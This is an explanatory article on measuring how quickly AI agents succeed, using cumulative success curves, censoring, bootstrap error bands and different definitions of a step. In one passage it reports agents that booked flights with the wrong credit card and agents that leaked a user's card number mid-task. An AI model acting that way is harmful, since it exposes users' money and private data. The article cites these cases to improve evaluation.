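# Measuring how quickly AI agents succeed: cumulative success curves and steps-to-threshold metrics

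## Why a final success rate can hide differences between agents

An AI agent is a program that works on a task by acting, observing the result and acting again. In most current agents, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) chooses each action. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions and carries out the actions it chooses. The agent's environment is whatever it acts on, such as a website, a folder of files or an airline's booking system. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way to check the results. They most often publish the share of tasks solved, which doesn't show how quickly an agent solved them. Two agents can solve the same number of tasks even if one takes several times as many actions as the other.

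### One task, step by step

SWE-bench is a benchmark made from problems people reported in real open-source software. The agent gets a copy of the project and the text of one report, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. In a post about GPT-5, the benchmark's maintainers printed the code of a very small harness, mini-SWE-agent, which shows the whole loop (SWE-bench, 2025). The model reads the report and replies with some reasoning and exactly one command. The harness runs the command and sends back the output. A step is one such exchange, consisting of an action by the agent and the observation that the environment returns.

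An agent might list the project's files at step 1, read a suspicious one at step 2, write a script that reproduces the bug at step 3, edit the code at step 4 and rerun the script at step 5. When it finishes, it issues a special command that submits its work and ends the attempt, which is called a run. A run also ends if the agent uses up its budget, which here was 250 steps or three dollars' worth of model calls, whichever ran out first.

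The final success rate is the share of runs that have succeeded when the budget ends. The front page of SWE-bench lists this figure for each entry as "% Resolved".

### Two agents that both score 80%

Two hypothetical agents, A and B, each attempt the same ten tasks once, with a budget of 20 steps per task. Each agent fails two tasks.

| Agent | Steps at which its eight successful runs first succeed | Solved by step 10 | Solved by step 20 |
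|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 80% | 80% |
| B | 6, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19 | 20% | 80% |

With a budget of 20 steps the agents tie. With a budget of 10, A still scores 80% and B scores 20%, although nothing about either agent has changed. (This assumes that B would take the same first ten steps under the tighter limit. A real agent that knows its limit might hurry.)

The case for measuring speed generalises from this:

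1. A final success rate is one point on a curve, namely the share of runs that have succeeded by each step, read at the last step.
2. Many different curves lead to the same point.
3. Steps cost money or time, or risk an action that nobody can undo.
4. So two agents with equal final rates need not be equally valuable.

### Do the premises hold?

The final success rate is, almost by definition, the last point on the cumulative success curve. A run that has succeeded by step 10 has also succeeded by step 20, so the curve never falls. The practical difficulty is deciding at which step a run succeeded. SWE-bench treated a task as unsolved until the agent submitted its work, and called this a slight simplification, because an agent may finish the repair and then keep testing it.

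There are 2,220,075 ways to place eight first successes within 20 steps, and all the resulting curves end at 80%. Some real agents with similar final scores also differ in when they succeed. In the same post, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 finished about level, but GPT-5 gained very little after 30 steps while Sonnet 4 kept gaining until around step 100. If both had been stopped at step 30, GPT-5 would probably have been clearly ahead.

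More recent results point the same way. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CODA-BENCH*, set agents 1,009 data-analysis tasks in which they first had to find the right files among an average of 980. Three of their entries used the same model, GPT-5.5, in different harnesses:

| Harness | Tasks solved | Average turns | Average tokens | Estimated cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 60.3% | 6.8 | 380,558 | $1.39 |
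| OpenHands | 59.7% | 18.1 | 154,913 | $0.65 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 61.1% | 32.5 | 101,017 | $0.39 |

Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and providers charge by the token. The scores are within 1.5 points of each other, but the number of turns differs nearly fivefold. Different models can also have similar scores but take very different numbers of steps. On a multilingual version of SWE-bench, *AgentCompass* (AgentCompass Team, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 77%, averaging 19 steps, while Kimi-K2.6 scored between 77% and 78%, averaging 51 steps.

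These averages are weaker evidence than they look because they include failed runs. An agent that fails often will tend to have a long average even if it succeeds quickly. *Fara-1.5* (2026) tested three sizes of a model that operates web pages. The smaller models took more steps on average, but all three sizes took very similar numbers of steps on the tasks that they all solved. Failed runs do tend to be longer. For OpenHands working on software problems, *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) found that 80% of the successes came within 25 rounds, while it took 54 rounds to cover 80% of the failures. In the three GPT-5.5 entries, the failure rates are nearly equal, so the gap in turns can't come from one harness failing more often, but it could still come from one harness taking more turns to fail. Of these comparisons, only the one between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 counts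 successes step by step, so only that one shows two different curves directly.

The premise about cost is the weakest, given the results in the GPT-5.5 table. Codex CLI took the fewest turns but was the most expensive entry, at three and a half times the cost of mini-SWE-agent, which took the most. Codex CLI used about 56,000 tokens per turn and mini-SWE-agent about 3,100, so a turn is not the same amount of work in the two harnesses. Ranking them by turns to find the cheaper one would give the wrong order.

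The same thing can happen to A and B. If their failed runs use all 20 steps, A takes 86 steps across the ten tasks and B takes 143. A is cheaper if each step costs the same for both agents, but B is cheaper if A's steps cost more than about 1.7 times as much as B's.

Within a single agent, it is much safer to assume that a longer run costs more. Mini-SWE-agent sends the model the entire conversation so far at every step, so later steps involve more text and cost more. *SWE-Effi* (2025), a re-evaluation of software agents under limited resources, describes a "token snowball" effect and a pattern of "expensive failures", in which agents use a lot of resources on tasks they will never solve. It also found a trade-off between doing well on a token budget and doing well on a time budget, so token use and time should be measured separately.

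One advantage of step counts over dollar costs is that they don't become outdated when a provider changes its prices. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) noted in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that the price of OpenAI's o3 had dropped by 80% since its release, which changed every dollar comparison involving o3.

A final success rate can also hide irreversible actions. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help read agents' logs and found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. They also pointed out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's card number while failing the task. Each further step gives an agent another chance to make such a mistake, but the number of steps is a poor guide to the risk. A three-step run can include a ruinous purchase, and an agent that only reads files can take 200 steps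 without harming anything. Assessing the risk requires looking at which actions the agent took.

The conclusion still holds because it is only that agents with equal final success rates can differ in value. To show that A is better than B, we would also need to know how much to penalize each step, which the success data don't tell us.

### If only eventual success matters

Speed does not always matter. If a company leaves a cheap model to work through old bug reports over a weekend, B's eight repairs are worth as much as A's on Monday morning. Similarly, an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can break into a certain kind of server at all needs only a yes or a no, so a success at step 19 counts as much as an earlier one.

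Published work supports this view. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) distinguished between using benchmarks to learn what makes models better and using them to choose what to put into a product. For the first, scientific use, they thought dollar costs could sensibly be left out, because prices change and favour large providers. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey of efficiency research, still puts effectiveness first, because a method that uses few resources but fails to solve the task isn't usefully efficient. It recommends comparing resource use between agents that perform about equally well, or comparing success under a fixed budget. An agent that solved two of the ten tasks at its first step and then gave up would be very fast but of little use.

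Evaluators can't observe eventual success, only success within a chosen budget. B could solve eight tasks, but it would have solved only two in a 10-step test. The effect can be far larger than that. AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions, solved close to 0% of its problems at the first attempt, over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million, according to figures from its developers that Kapoor and colleagues cite. It's hard to say which of these rates represents AlphaCode's ability.

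The right-hand end of the curve is useful even to an evaluator who has no interest in speed. A's last success came at step 9 of 20, while B was still solving tasks at steps 17 and 19. 80% therefore looks like a ceiling for A, whereas B might have solved more tasks with more steps, though ten tasks are far too few to be confident of either. If steps are cheap and both curves levelled off long before the budget ended, the final rate gives such an evaluator nearly everything they want, and a measure of speed adds little. Speed matters more when a curve is still rising at the cutoff or when somebody has to pay for the steps.

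### From accuracy alone to accuracy and cost

*AI Agents That Matter* showed that agents with similar accuracy can differ greatly in cost. In 2024, several elaborate agents claimed top scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Kapoor and colleagues reran three of them (LDB, LATS and Reflexion) alongside some simple alternatives. One alternative, called "warming", asks the model again, up to five times, whenever its program fails the example tests, and makes the answers slightly more random each time. There was no significant difference in accuracy between warming and the best of the elaborate agents, but Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. None of the papers that introduced the three agents had made cost a headline figure.

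They explained that measuring accuracy alone rewards spending. If retrying raises the score, a developer can climb a leaderboard without any new ideas about agent design. They therefore wanted cost controlled even in studies where cost isn't of interest in itself, which partly answers the objection above. They proposed plotting accuracy against cost to find the agents that no other agent beats on both, and publishing token counts so that readers can recalculate costs at current prices. They measured dollars and running time rather than steps.

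A year later, the same group's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* applied the proposal in 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. On one set of web tasks, two combinations of model and harness were within two percentage points of each other in accuracy, but one cost $171 to test and the other $1,577. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that evaluations still rarely reported costs.

Practice in research papers has not changed much since then. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) found that task completion remains the most common metric and listed cost and efficiency among the gaps in current evaluations. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) checked the papers behind eight agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, and found that none disclosed the cost of running the agents. Their audit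 was a pilot with a single auditor. Most of the benchmark papers are also old by this field's standards, so they show how the benchmarks began better than how people use them now.

Public leaderboards have changed more. In March 2026, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) noted that the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, lacked the detailed cost tracking of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The leaderboard for version 2.1 shows a dollar figure beside each accuracy. Last summer, two entries at the top had accuracies of 83.8% and 83.1%, but the first cost $552.67 and the second $2,059.19, nearly four times as much. Independent testers publish such figures too. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page gives cost per task and output tokens. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) table lists cost, tokens and duration, with Claude Opus 5 in first place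 at 97%, $1.29 and a little under ten minutes per task. The next two models also score above 96%, so success rate barely distinguishes the leaders.

Reporting on steps has not made the same progress. Vals AI's table has no column for them. Zhang and colleagues include average turns in their main results, and *AgentCompass* gives average steps in an appendix, but both average over successes and failures together. The recent work closest to a success curve measures spending instead of steps. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit that found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, used cost-aware curves to compare agents before and after the repairs. Some agents solved more tasks and used tokens more efficiently after the repairs, while others used tokens less efficiently.

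## How a cumulative success curve is constructed

A cumulative success curve needs one number from each run, the first-success step. This is the step at which the run first meets the success criterion, written $T_i$ for run $i$. A run that never meets the criterion has no first-success step. The height of the curve at step $t$ is the share of all runs that have succeeded by then:

$$P(t) = \frac{\text{number of runs with } T_i \le t}{\text{number of all runs}}$$

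A failed run counts in the denominator but never in the numerator, so it keeps the curve below 100% however large the budget is. *TIDE* (2026), a set of diagnostic measures for language-model agents, defines the same curve for tasks solved within the first $t$ turns.

### Drawing and reading the curve

Agents A and B each ran once on each of ten tasks, so each success raises that agent's curve by ten percentage points. The table omits only steps at which neither agent gains a success.

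| Step | New successes, A | P(t), A | New successes, B | P(t), B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 2 | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 10% |
| 7 | 1 | 60% | 0 | 10% |
| 8 | 1 | 70% | 0 | 10% |
| 9 | 1 | 80% | 1 | 20% |
| 11 | 0 | 80% | 1 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 80% | 1 | 40% |
| 14 | 0 | 80% | 1 | 50% |
| 15 | 0 | 80% | 1 | 60% |
| 17 | 0 | 80% | 1 | 70% |
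| 19 | 0 | 80% | 1 | 80% |

Each curve is a staircase, flat between successes and rising at each one. Its height at a given step is the success rate the agent would have had if the budget had ended there (assuming, as before, that a tighter limit wouldn't change its behaviour). Someone with a hard limit of 12 steps needs only the curves' heights at step 12, which are 80% and 40%.

The slope is the number of percentage points gained per step. A climbs from 0% at step 2 to 80% at step 9, or about 11.4 points per step. B makes the same climb from step 5 to step 19, at half that rate. The slope counts new successes as a share of all runs, including those that have already finished, so it differs from the success hazard, which is the chance that a still-unsolved run succeeds at the next step. B gains ten points at both step 6 and step 19, but one of ten unsolved runs succeeds at step 6 and one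 of three at step 19.

The vertical gap between two curves is the difference in success rate at a given step, and the horizontal gap is the difference in steps needed to reach a given success rate. The vertical gap between A and B is widest from step 8 to step 10, where a user limited to that many steps would complete 60 percentage points fewer tasks with B. The horizontal gap at the 50% level is eight steps, since A reaches 50% at step 6 and B at step 14.

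In *TIDE*, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved 80.7% of 140 tasks in AlfWorld, a text simulation of household chores, but Gemini's curve rose earlier.

A's curve is never below B's and is mostly above it, so A is at least as good at every budget up to 20 steps. But curves often cross. In *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms*, Hoos and Stützle (2013) plotted the curves of two randomized search algorithms on the same logic problem. The first was ahead for about 120 steps, but its curve levelled off near 9%, and the second overtook it. If an experimenter had compared success rates at a single cutoff, the choice of cutoff would have determined which algorithm looked better.

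### Deciding when a run has succeeded

In the bug-fixing example from the previous section, the agent repairs the code at step 4, checks it, and submits it at step 6. The first-success step is 4 if the evaluator silently runs the project's tests after every step, but 6 if only submitted work counts. Both rules are reasonable, since a user has to wait for the submission, while a researcher who wants to know how fast the agent finds repairs may prefer silent tests, which don't penalise it for checking its work. But two agents' curves can't be compared if they were built under different rules.

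Silent tests also raise an awkward possibility. Suppose the repair at step 4 is correct and the agent breaks it again at step 5. There are at least three ways to score this:

- The success stands, because the run did reach a correct state. The curve never falls.
- The success counts only while it lasts. The curve then shows the share of runs in a correct state at each step, and it can go down.
- The first-success step is the one from which the work stays correct until the run ends. This curve never falls and finishes at the share of runs that ended correctly, but nobody can calculate it until the runs are over.

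The first option is the usual one. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used it in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* to test language models on seven benchmarks with unusually large budgets, with tokens on the horizontal axis. They let a model submit many answers in one run and gave it credit from the first correct one. For runs without feedback on the answers, they also scored only the first submission or only the last, which lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because models reached a good answer and then made it worse. There was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, because models that found a correct answer kept it.

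McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that the first or last submission is arguably closer to real use, because a user who receives five answers usually has nobody to say which one is right. The standard curve shows what an agent found at some point, so it can overstate what the agent would have handed over. Where the two differ, both are worth plotting.

Under the first-success rule, a single false pass from the checker permanently counts a run as a success. If a checker wrongly passes a bad answer with probability $p$ and its errors are independent, it will pass at least one of $N$ bad answers with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. At an error rate of 1% and one check per step, a run that never produces a correct answer has a 63% chance of counting as a success by step 100.

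McFadyen and colleagues did this calculation for separate attempts at the same question. They used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and compared its verdicts with those of two stronger models, which agreed with each other almost perfectly. The small judge passed one of 2,186 incorrect answers, which gives a worst-case inflation of 0.5% over ten attempts and 4.9% over a hundred. It also rejected 22 of 184 correct answers, the kind of error that makes a first success look later than it was or removes it from the record.

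On HealthBench, where scores are continuous, they found that the judge's errors were large but about equally likely to raise or lower a score, and argued that these errors cancel out. Such errors would cancel out in an average of all the scores, but their rule keeps the best score in each run, which is more likely than a typical score to contain an upward error.

### Three curves that are easy to confuse with it

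The first leaves out the failures. If we divide by the eight successes instead of the ten runs, the curves for A and B both end at 100%. In the previous section, one agent, which we can call C, solved two of ten tasks at its first step and then gave up. Its cumulative success curve is flat at 20%, but its curve of successes only is at 100% from the first step, better than A or B at every point. Hoos and Stützle avoid this by dividing by the total number of runs.

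A curve built only from successes shows how quickly an agent finishes the tasks it can do. It is less suitable for comparing agents, because each agent's curve covers only the tasks that agent solved. A weak agent that solves only the easy ones will look quick.

Another common plot shows pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds, against the number of attempts $k$. The AlphaCode figures in the previous section are points on such a curve. Each attempt starts afresh, whereas each step within a run builds on the earlier steps, including any mistakes in them.

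More attempts and longer attempts can have different effects. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the short runs raised the average success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, they raised it only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the six models did worse with the short runs. Hoos and Stützle point out that, in theory, splitting a long run into shorter ones makes no difference if the success hazard is constant. An agent then loses nothing by starting again, because its earlier steps hadn't brought it any closer to success.

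The third curve averages partial progress. *AgentBoard* (2024), an early benchmark of agents in nine environments, introduced a "progress rate" to record improvements that a success rate misses. On its results page, HKUST-NLP, the group behind the benchmark, defines this rate as the share of a task's sub-goals that the agent has completed, and plots it against the number of steps. GPT-4, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo kept making progress for 30 steps on household tasks and planning puzzles, while most of the models with publicly released weights stopped after about six. These models are long out of date, but the plot was one of the first to show that language-model agents can stop making progress well before they reach the step limit.

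A progress curve at 75% could mean that three quarters of the runs have finished, or that every run has completed three of its four sub-goals and none has finished. If the last sub-goal is the one that matters, such as sending a payment, an agent that never completes it is useless. But if every agent's success rate is near zero, the success curves are all flat and only a progress curve can distinguish the agents.

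Doerr, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *IOHprofiler*, a tool for comparing search algorithms, set several targets for each run and plotted the share of all run-target pairs in which the algorithm had reached the target by each point in the run. If the targets are sub-goals, every task has the same number of them, and a completed sub-goal stays completed, this plot is a progress curve. It is also the average of the success curves for the separate sub-goals. An evaluator who has recorded when each sub-goal was completed can plot those curves separately to see which sub-goal holds the agent up.

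### Runs that quit and runs that crash

A failed run can end because the agent gave up or because something outside stopped it. Suppose another agent has ten runs, each with a budget of ten steps. Four runs succeed by step 5. In three others, the agent declares the task impossible and quits at step 6. Of the remaining three, one succeeds at step 8 and two run out of steps. Five of the ten runs have succeeded, so the curve ends at 50%.

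Now suppose that the three runs didn't quit at step 6 but stopped because a server crashed. We would know only that they hadn't succeeded by then. Statisticians call such observations censored, and the standard way to deal with them is an estimate that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It follows the share of runs that remain unsolved. At each step with a success, it looks only at the runs still under observation and multiplies the unsolved share by the fraction of those that didn't succeed:

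1. After step 5, six of the ten runs are unsolved, so the unsolved share is 60%.
2. At step 6 three runs disappear. The share stays at 60%, but only three runs are left to observe.
3. At step 8 one of the three succeeds and two thirds don't. The unsolved share becomes 60% × 2/3 = 40%.

The estimated success rate is therefore 60%. In effect, the method applies the success rate of the three runs that continued to the three that crashed. One of the three that continued succeeded, so the method counts one of the crashed runs as a success too.

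The 60% estimate is sensible for runs that crashed but wrong for runs where the agent quit, because those runs failed and nothing about their outcome is missing. The method would also reward giving up. If the two hopeless runs had quit too, at step 7, the only run left at step 8 would be the one that succeeds. The unsolved share would then drop to zero, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate would be 100% for an agent that solved five tasks out of ten.

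Running out of budget needs no correction if every run has the same number of steps. A run that reaches step 20 without succeeding is censored, because it might have succeeded at step 25, but the curve stops at step 20 and we know the run's full history up to that point. The plain share and the Kaplan-Meier estimate are then identical. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, used the Kaplan-Meier estimate in a setting of this kind. Their agents could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one, as in the marshmallow test for children. The event was taking the small reward, so their curves fall from 100% as more agents give in. Agents that waited until the end were censored at step 20. Since no agent was censored earlier, the estimate equals the share of agents still waiting.

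The method becomes useful when runs stop at different steps for reasons unrelated to how well they were going. That condition is easy to break. The SWE-bench runs in the previous section had a money limit as well as a step limit, and an agent that reads a lot of text, as it may well do on difficult tasks, reaches the money limit in fewer steps. The runs that stopped early would then be worse than average, and the runs that continued would not represent them well.

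In doubtful cases, it's safer to give a range. With three crashed runs at step 6, the success rate at step 10 lies between 50% (if all three would have failed) and 80% (if all three would have succeeded). The evaluator can also repeat the lost runs, as McFadyen and colleagues did whenever a single call to a model took more than 90 minutes.

Their experiment also has an intermediate case, in which the harness ended a run when a judge found that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer three or more times in a row. These runs belong with the failures because the harness stopped the agent for not making progress, even though the agent hadn't quit.

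It would help if more evaluators published how their unsuccessful runs ended. When McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct, 31.0% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended in repeated answers and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. On Terminal-Bench, the figures were 21.0% and 13.2%. A larger token budget might therefore have changed the Terminal-Bench result, but it could hardly have changed the one on SWE-Bench Pro.

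### Error bands and paired comparisons

A curve from ten tasks would look different with ten other tasks. The usual way to show how different is the bootstrap, which treats the tasks in the benchmark as a stand-in for all the tasks that could have been in it. To put a band on A's curve:

1. Draw ten tasks at random from the ten, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take every run that belongs to each drawn task and calculate the curve.
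3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. At each step, mark the range that contains the middle 95% of the heights.

At step 10 the band for A goes from 50% to 100%, and the band for B from 0% to 50%.

The draw has to be of tasks, not runs, because an agent that solves a task once will probably solve it again, so five runs on one task give less information than five runs on different tasks. Suppose an evaluator makes five runs on each of 100 tasks and about half succeed. Treating the 500 runs as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points for the success rate. If the five runs on a task always ended the same way, there would be only 100 independent results, and the standard error would be 5 points. For actual agents, it is somewhere in between.

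*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups of answers because treating repeated answers to a question as independent understates the error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with differently worded versions of a question. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

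Readers should check what a published band represents. The bands around McFadyen and colleagues' curves for repeated submissions show how much the six models differ. They would be narrow if the models scored similarly on the 12 FrontierMath problems, even though 12 other problems might have given a very different result.

If two agents attempted the same tasks, checking whether their bands overlap wastes information. It is better to take the difference between the agents on each task and put a band on that difference. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports that Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explained why this paired comparison is more powerful than comparing averages, and that Wang later showed it can be several times more powerful.

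For A and B at step 10, the answer depends on something that the curves don't show, namely which tasks each agent had solved. The difference is 60 points either way, but here are two possibilities:

| Which tasks B had solved by step 10 | Solved by A only | Solved by B only | 95% band for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that A had also solved | 6 | 0 | 30 to 90 points |
| The two that A had failed | 8 | 2 | 0 to 100 points |

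In the first case, the evidence that A is ahead at step 10 is fairly good, even though the separate bands for A and B touch at 50%. In the second case, the evidence is much weaker, because the agents seem to be good at different things and another set of tasks might have suited B. Pairing helps when the agents tend to succeed on the same tasks, which usually happens when some tasks are harder than others.

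The bootstrap understates uncertainty at the start of a curve. Agent A had no successes by step 2, so every resample gives 0% and the band has zero width. Yet an agent with a true success rate of 25% by step 2 would show no successes in ten tasks about one time in 18.

The band also applies to only one step at a time. If an evaluator looks at 20 steps and tests only the one with the widest gap between the curves, there were 20 opportunities for a wide gap to arise by chance. The evaluator should choose the step before seeing the curves or correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* includes such corrections for comparisons between many models, and the same reasoning applies to many steps.

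### Where the curve comes from

The cumulative success curve is a new use of an old idea. It has the same form as Kaplan and Meier's survival curve turned upside down, with success in place of death. Hoos and Stützle applied the idea to algorithms in a paper on randomised search that first appeared in 1998. They thought researchers relied too much on average running times. Suppose an algorithm takes 100 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 100 seconds, and we want a time limit that gives a 99% chance of success. From the average alone, we can guarantee only that 10,000 seconds is enough. If we use the standard deviation as well, we can lower the limit to 1,100 seconds. If we also know that the running times follow an exponential distribution, which was realistic for several of the algorithms they studied, we can lower it to 460 seconds.

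*Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (Dolan and Moré, 2002) compares programs that solve optimisation problems, where some programs fail on some problems. Averaging the times means discarding any problem that one program failed, which is unfair to the programs that solved it. Giving failures a penalty time means choosing an arbitrary penalty. A performance profile avoids both difficulties because a failure never adds to the curve. The horizontal axis is a program's time divided by the fastest program's time on the same problem, and the curve shows the share of problems the program solved within that ratio. The left-hand end shows how often the program was the fastest, and the right-hand end shows how many problems it could solve. In one test, LOQO was the fastest on 61% of the problems, but SNOPT solved over 90% if it could take more than 40 times as long as the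 fastest program.

Earlier versions of this plot existed, as *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) points out, but Dolan and Moré's paper made it popular. Its disadvantage is that a program's curve depends on which other programs are tested. If somebody adds a faster program, the ratios for all the others get worse.

Jorge Moré and Stefan Wild's 2009 data profiles don't have this problem. In *BMOBench*, Al-Dujaili and Sundaram (2018) describe the horizontal axis as the number of times the program has evaluated a candidate solution, divided by the number of variables in the problem. The division accounts for larger problems needing more work. Performance profiles and data profiles are still among the most widely used tools in their field, according to *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026).

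| Curve | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis |
|---|---|---|
| Survival curve | Time | Share of cases in which the event hasn't happened yet |
| Run-length distribution (Hoos and Stützle's curve) | Search steps | Share of runs on one problem that have solved it |
| Performance profile | Time as a multiple of the best program's time | Share of problems solved |
| Data profile | Evaluations per variable | Share of problems solved |
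| Cumulative success curve | Agent's steps | Share of runs that have succeeded |

Hoos and Stützle's curve describes a single problem that the algorithm attempts hundreds of times, whereas an agent's curve usually pools many tasks with only a few runs on each. They warned against pooling, using the example of a search algorithm called WSAT run on 100 random logic problems. On each problem the success hazard was roughly constant, so there was no best moment to abandon a search and start again. The pooled curve nevertheless seemed to show one, at about 750 steps. This happened because the easy problems were solved early, which left mostly runs on hard problems, and there was no reason to restart at that point on any individual problem.

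A pooled curve that flattens after step 30 may come from an agent that gets stuck, or from a benchmark with many easy tasks and a few very hard ones. Separate curves for each task would distinguish the two, but with five runs per task, each success moves the curve by 20 percentage points, which is too coarse to show much. Grouping tasks by difficulty is a practical compromise, as long as the evaluator judges difficulty by something other than the runs in the curve.

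## What counts as a step

For agents A and B, a step was one action followed by one observation. Researchers also count steps in other ways, and the same run can have six times as many steps under one definition as under another.

In the bug repair example, the agent sends six commands, the last of which submits its work. *AgentCompass* defines a step as one reply from the model, together with any tool call in it and the observation that comes back, so this run has six steps. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025), which compares three coding agents, counts each thought, action and result separately, so the same run could have 18 steps.

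ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games where the player must work out the rules and the goal. Under ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, only an input that affects the state of the game counts as an action. Reasoning, tool calls and retries do not count. A similar rule for software might count only writing the script, editing the code and submitting, for a total of three steps.

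The unit can even change within one paper. In *AgentCompass*, all seven models averaged between 4.0 and 4.3 steps on SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, but their averages on the multilingual SWE-bench ranged from 19 to 100. The SciCode problems have 4.2 scored parts on average, and the harness allowed up to 30 tool uses within each part. The SciCode figure is therefore probably a count of parts, which is a poor measure of how much the models used their tools.

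Comparing runs of the same agent is safer. If an agent produces thoughts, actions and results in roughly constant proportions, changing the unit multiplies the length of all its runs by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. Because some agents are wordier than others, Majgaonkar and colleagues compared agents mainly in relative terms. On SWE-bench Verified, failed runs by Prometheus were 74 steps longer on average than its successful runs, and failed runs by OpenHands were 45 steps longer. But the percentage difference was larger for OpenHands, at 82% compared with 51% for Prometheus.

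| Unit | What it measures | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Environment actions | Inputs to the website, project or game | Reasoning, and how much a single input does |
| Model calls | How often the model reads its input and replies | Several actions, or very long reasoning, in one reply |
| Tool calls | Requests for the harness to run something | The work inside the tool, which may be a whole second agent |
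| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | The size of the model, and any computing done by tools |
| Money | The bill at current prices | Discounts and price changes |
| Elapsed time | How long the user waits | Work done in parallel, and how busy the provider's servers were |

### Five commands in one call

Suppose one agent sends five commands in a single call and another sends the same five one at a time. The task description takes up 2,000 tokens, and each command and its output add 500 tokens to the conversation. Each call takes 10 seconds and each command takes 2 seconds.

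| | Five commands in one call | One command in each of five calls |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 5 | 5 |
| Model calls | 1 | 5 |
| Tokens the model reads | 2,000 | 15,000 |
| Elapsed time | 20 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Chances to change course before the last command | 0 | 4 |

The second agent reads more text because each call includes the whole conversation so far, but it sees the output of every command before choosing the next. This doesn't help if the five commands read five unrelated files. But if the fourth command edits a file that the second one reads, the first agent has to write the edit before seeing the file. The first agent's remaining commands may also run after an early one fails, which is dangerous if one of them deletes something.

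The first agent gets only one observation, so it seems most natural to count its five commands as one step and also publish the number of commands per step. Counting commands alone would still be ambiguous, because a programmer can join five commands on one line or put them in a script, even under Mini-SWE-agent's rule of one command per reply.

Counting commands instead of calls can reverse the ranking of A and B. Suppose A sends three commands in every call, B sends one, and each success comes with the last command in a call. After 10 calls, A has solved 80% of the tasks and B 20%. After 10 commands, A has solved 10% and B 20%, and after 20 commands, A has solved 50% and B 80%. The comparison in commands has to stop at 20, because B's budget of 20 calls allows only 20 commands, while A's allows 60.

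*Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 long web tasks and counted each model call as a step. Claude Opus 4.6 sent exactly one action per call, while GPT-5.4 averaged 2.03 and sent as many as 24. GPT-5.4 therefore took fewer steps per task than Opus (64.4 against 81.3) but more actions (roughly 131 against 81). The paper's efficiency measure, which divides the score on each task by its steps, puts GPT-5.4 slightly ahead, at 1.15% against 1.06%. Dividing by actions instead would probably put Opus ahead by nearly two to one.

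The budget was also measured in calls, so with 100 calls per task, GPT-5.4 could take about 200 actions and Opus only 100. Opus reached the limit on 39% of tasks but still met every requirement on 44.5% of all tasks, compared with 33.5% for GPT-5.4.

Jang and colleagues regard batching as a real gain and suggest training or prompting models to do more of it. GPT-5.4 often batched actions with predictable results, such as typing a query and pressing enter, which saved round trips to the model. That is a good reason to count calls when somebody is waiting for the answer, but a weaker one when a click could make a purchase. Actions also vary in how much work they do. In eight runs, GPT-5.4 filled a spreadsheet by encoding the whole table in one action and pasting it, where another agent might have typed it cell by cell.

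*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026) proposes counting a group of actions as one step if somebody could carry them all out correctly from the same screenshot. Two graduate students wrote out the shortest procedures they could find for 369 desktop tasks, first action by action and then in groups. Grouping reduced the average length of spreadsheet tasks in LibreOffice Calc from 13.2 steps to 4.5, but Chrome tasks shrank only from 5.8 to 4.3. Grouping saves less where actions keep opening new windows or otherwise changing the screen.

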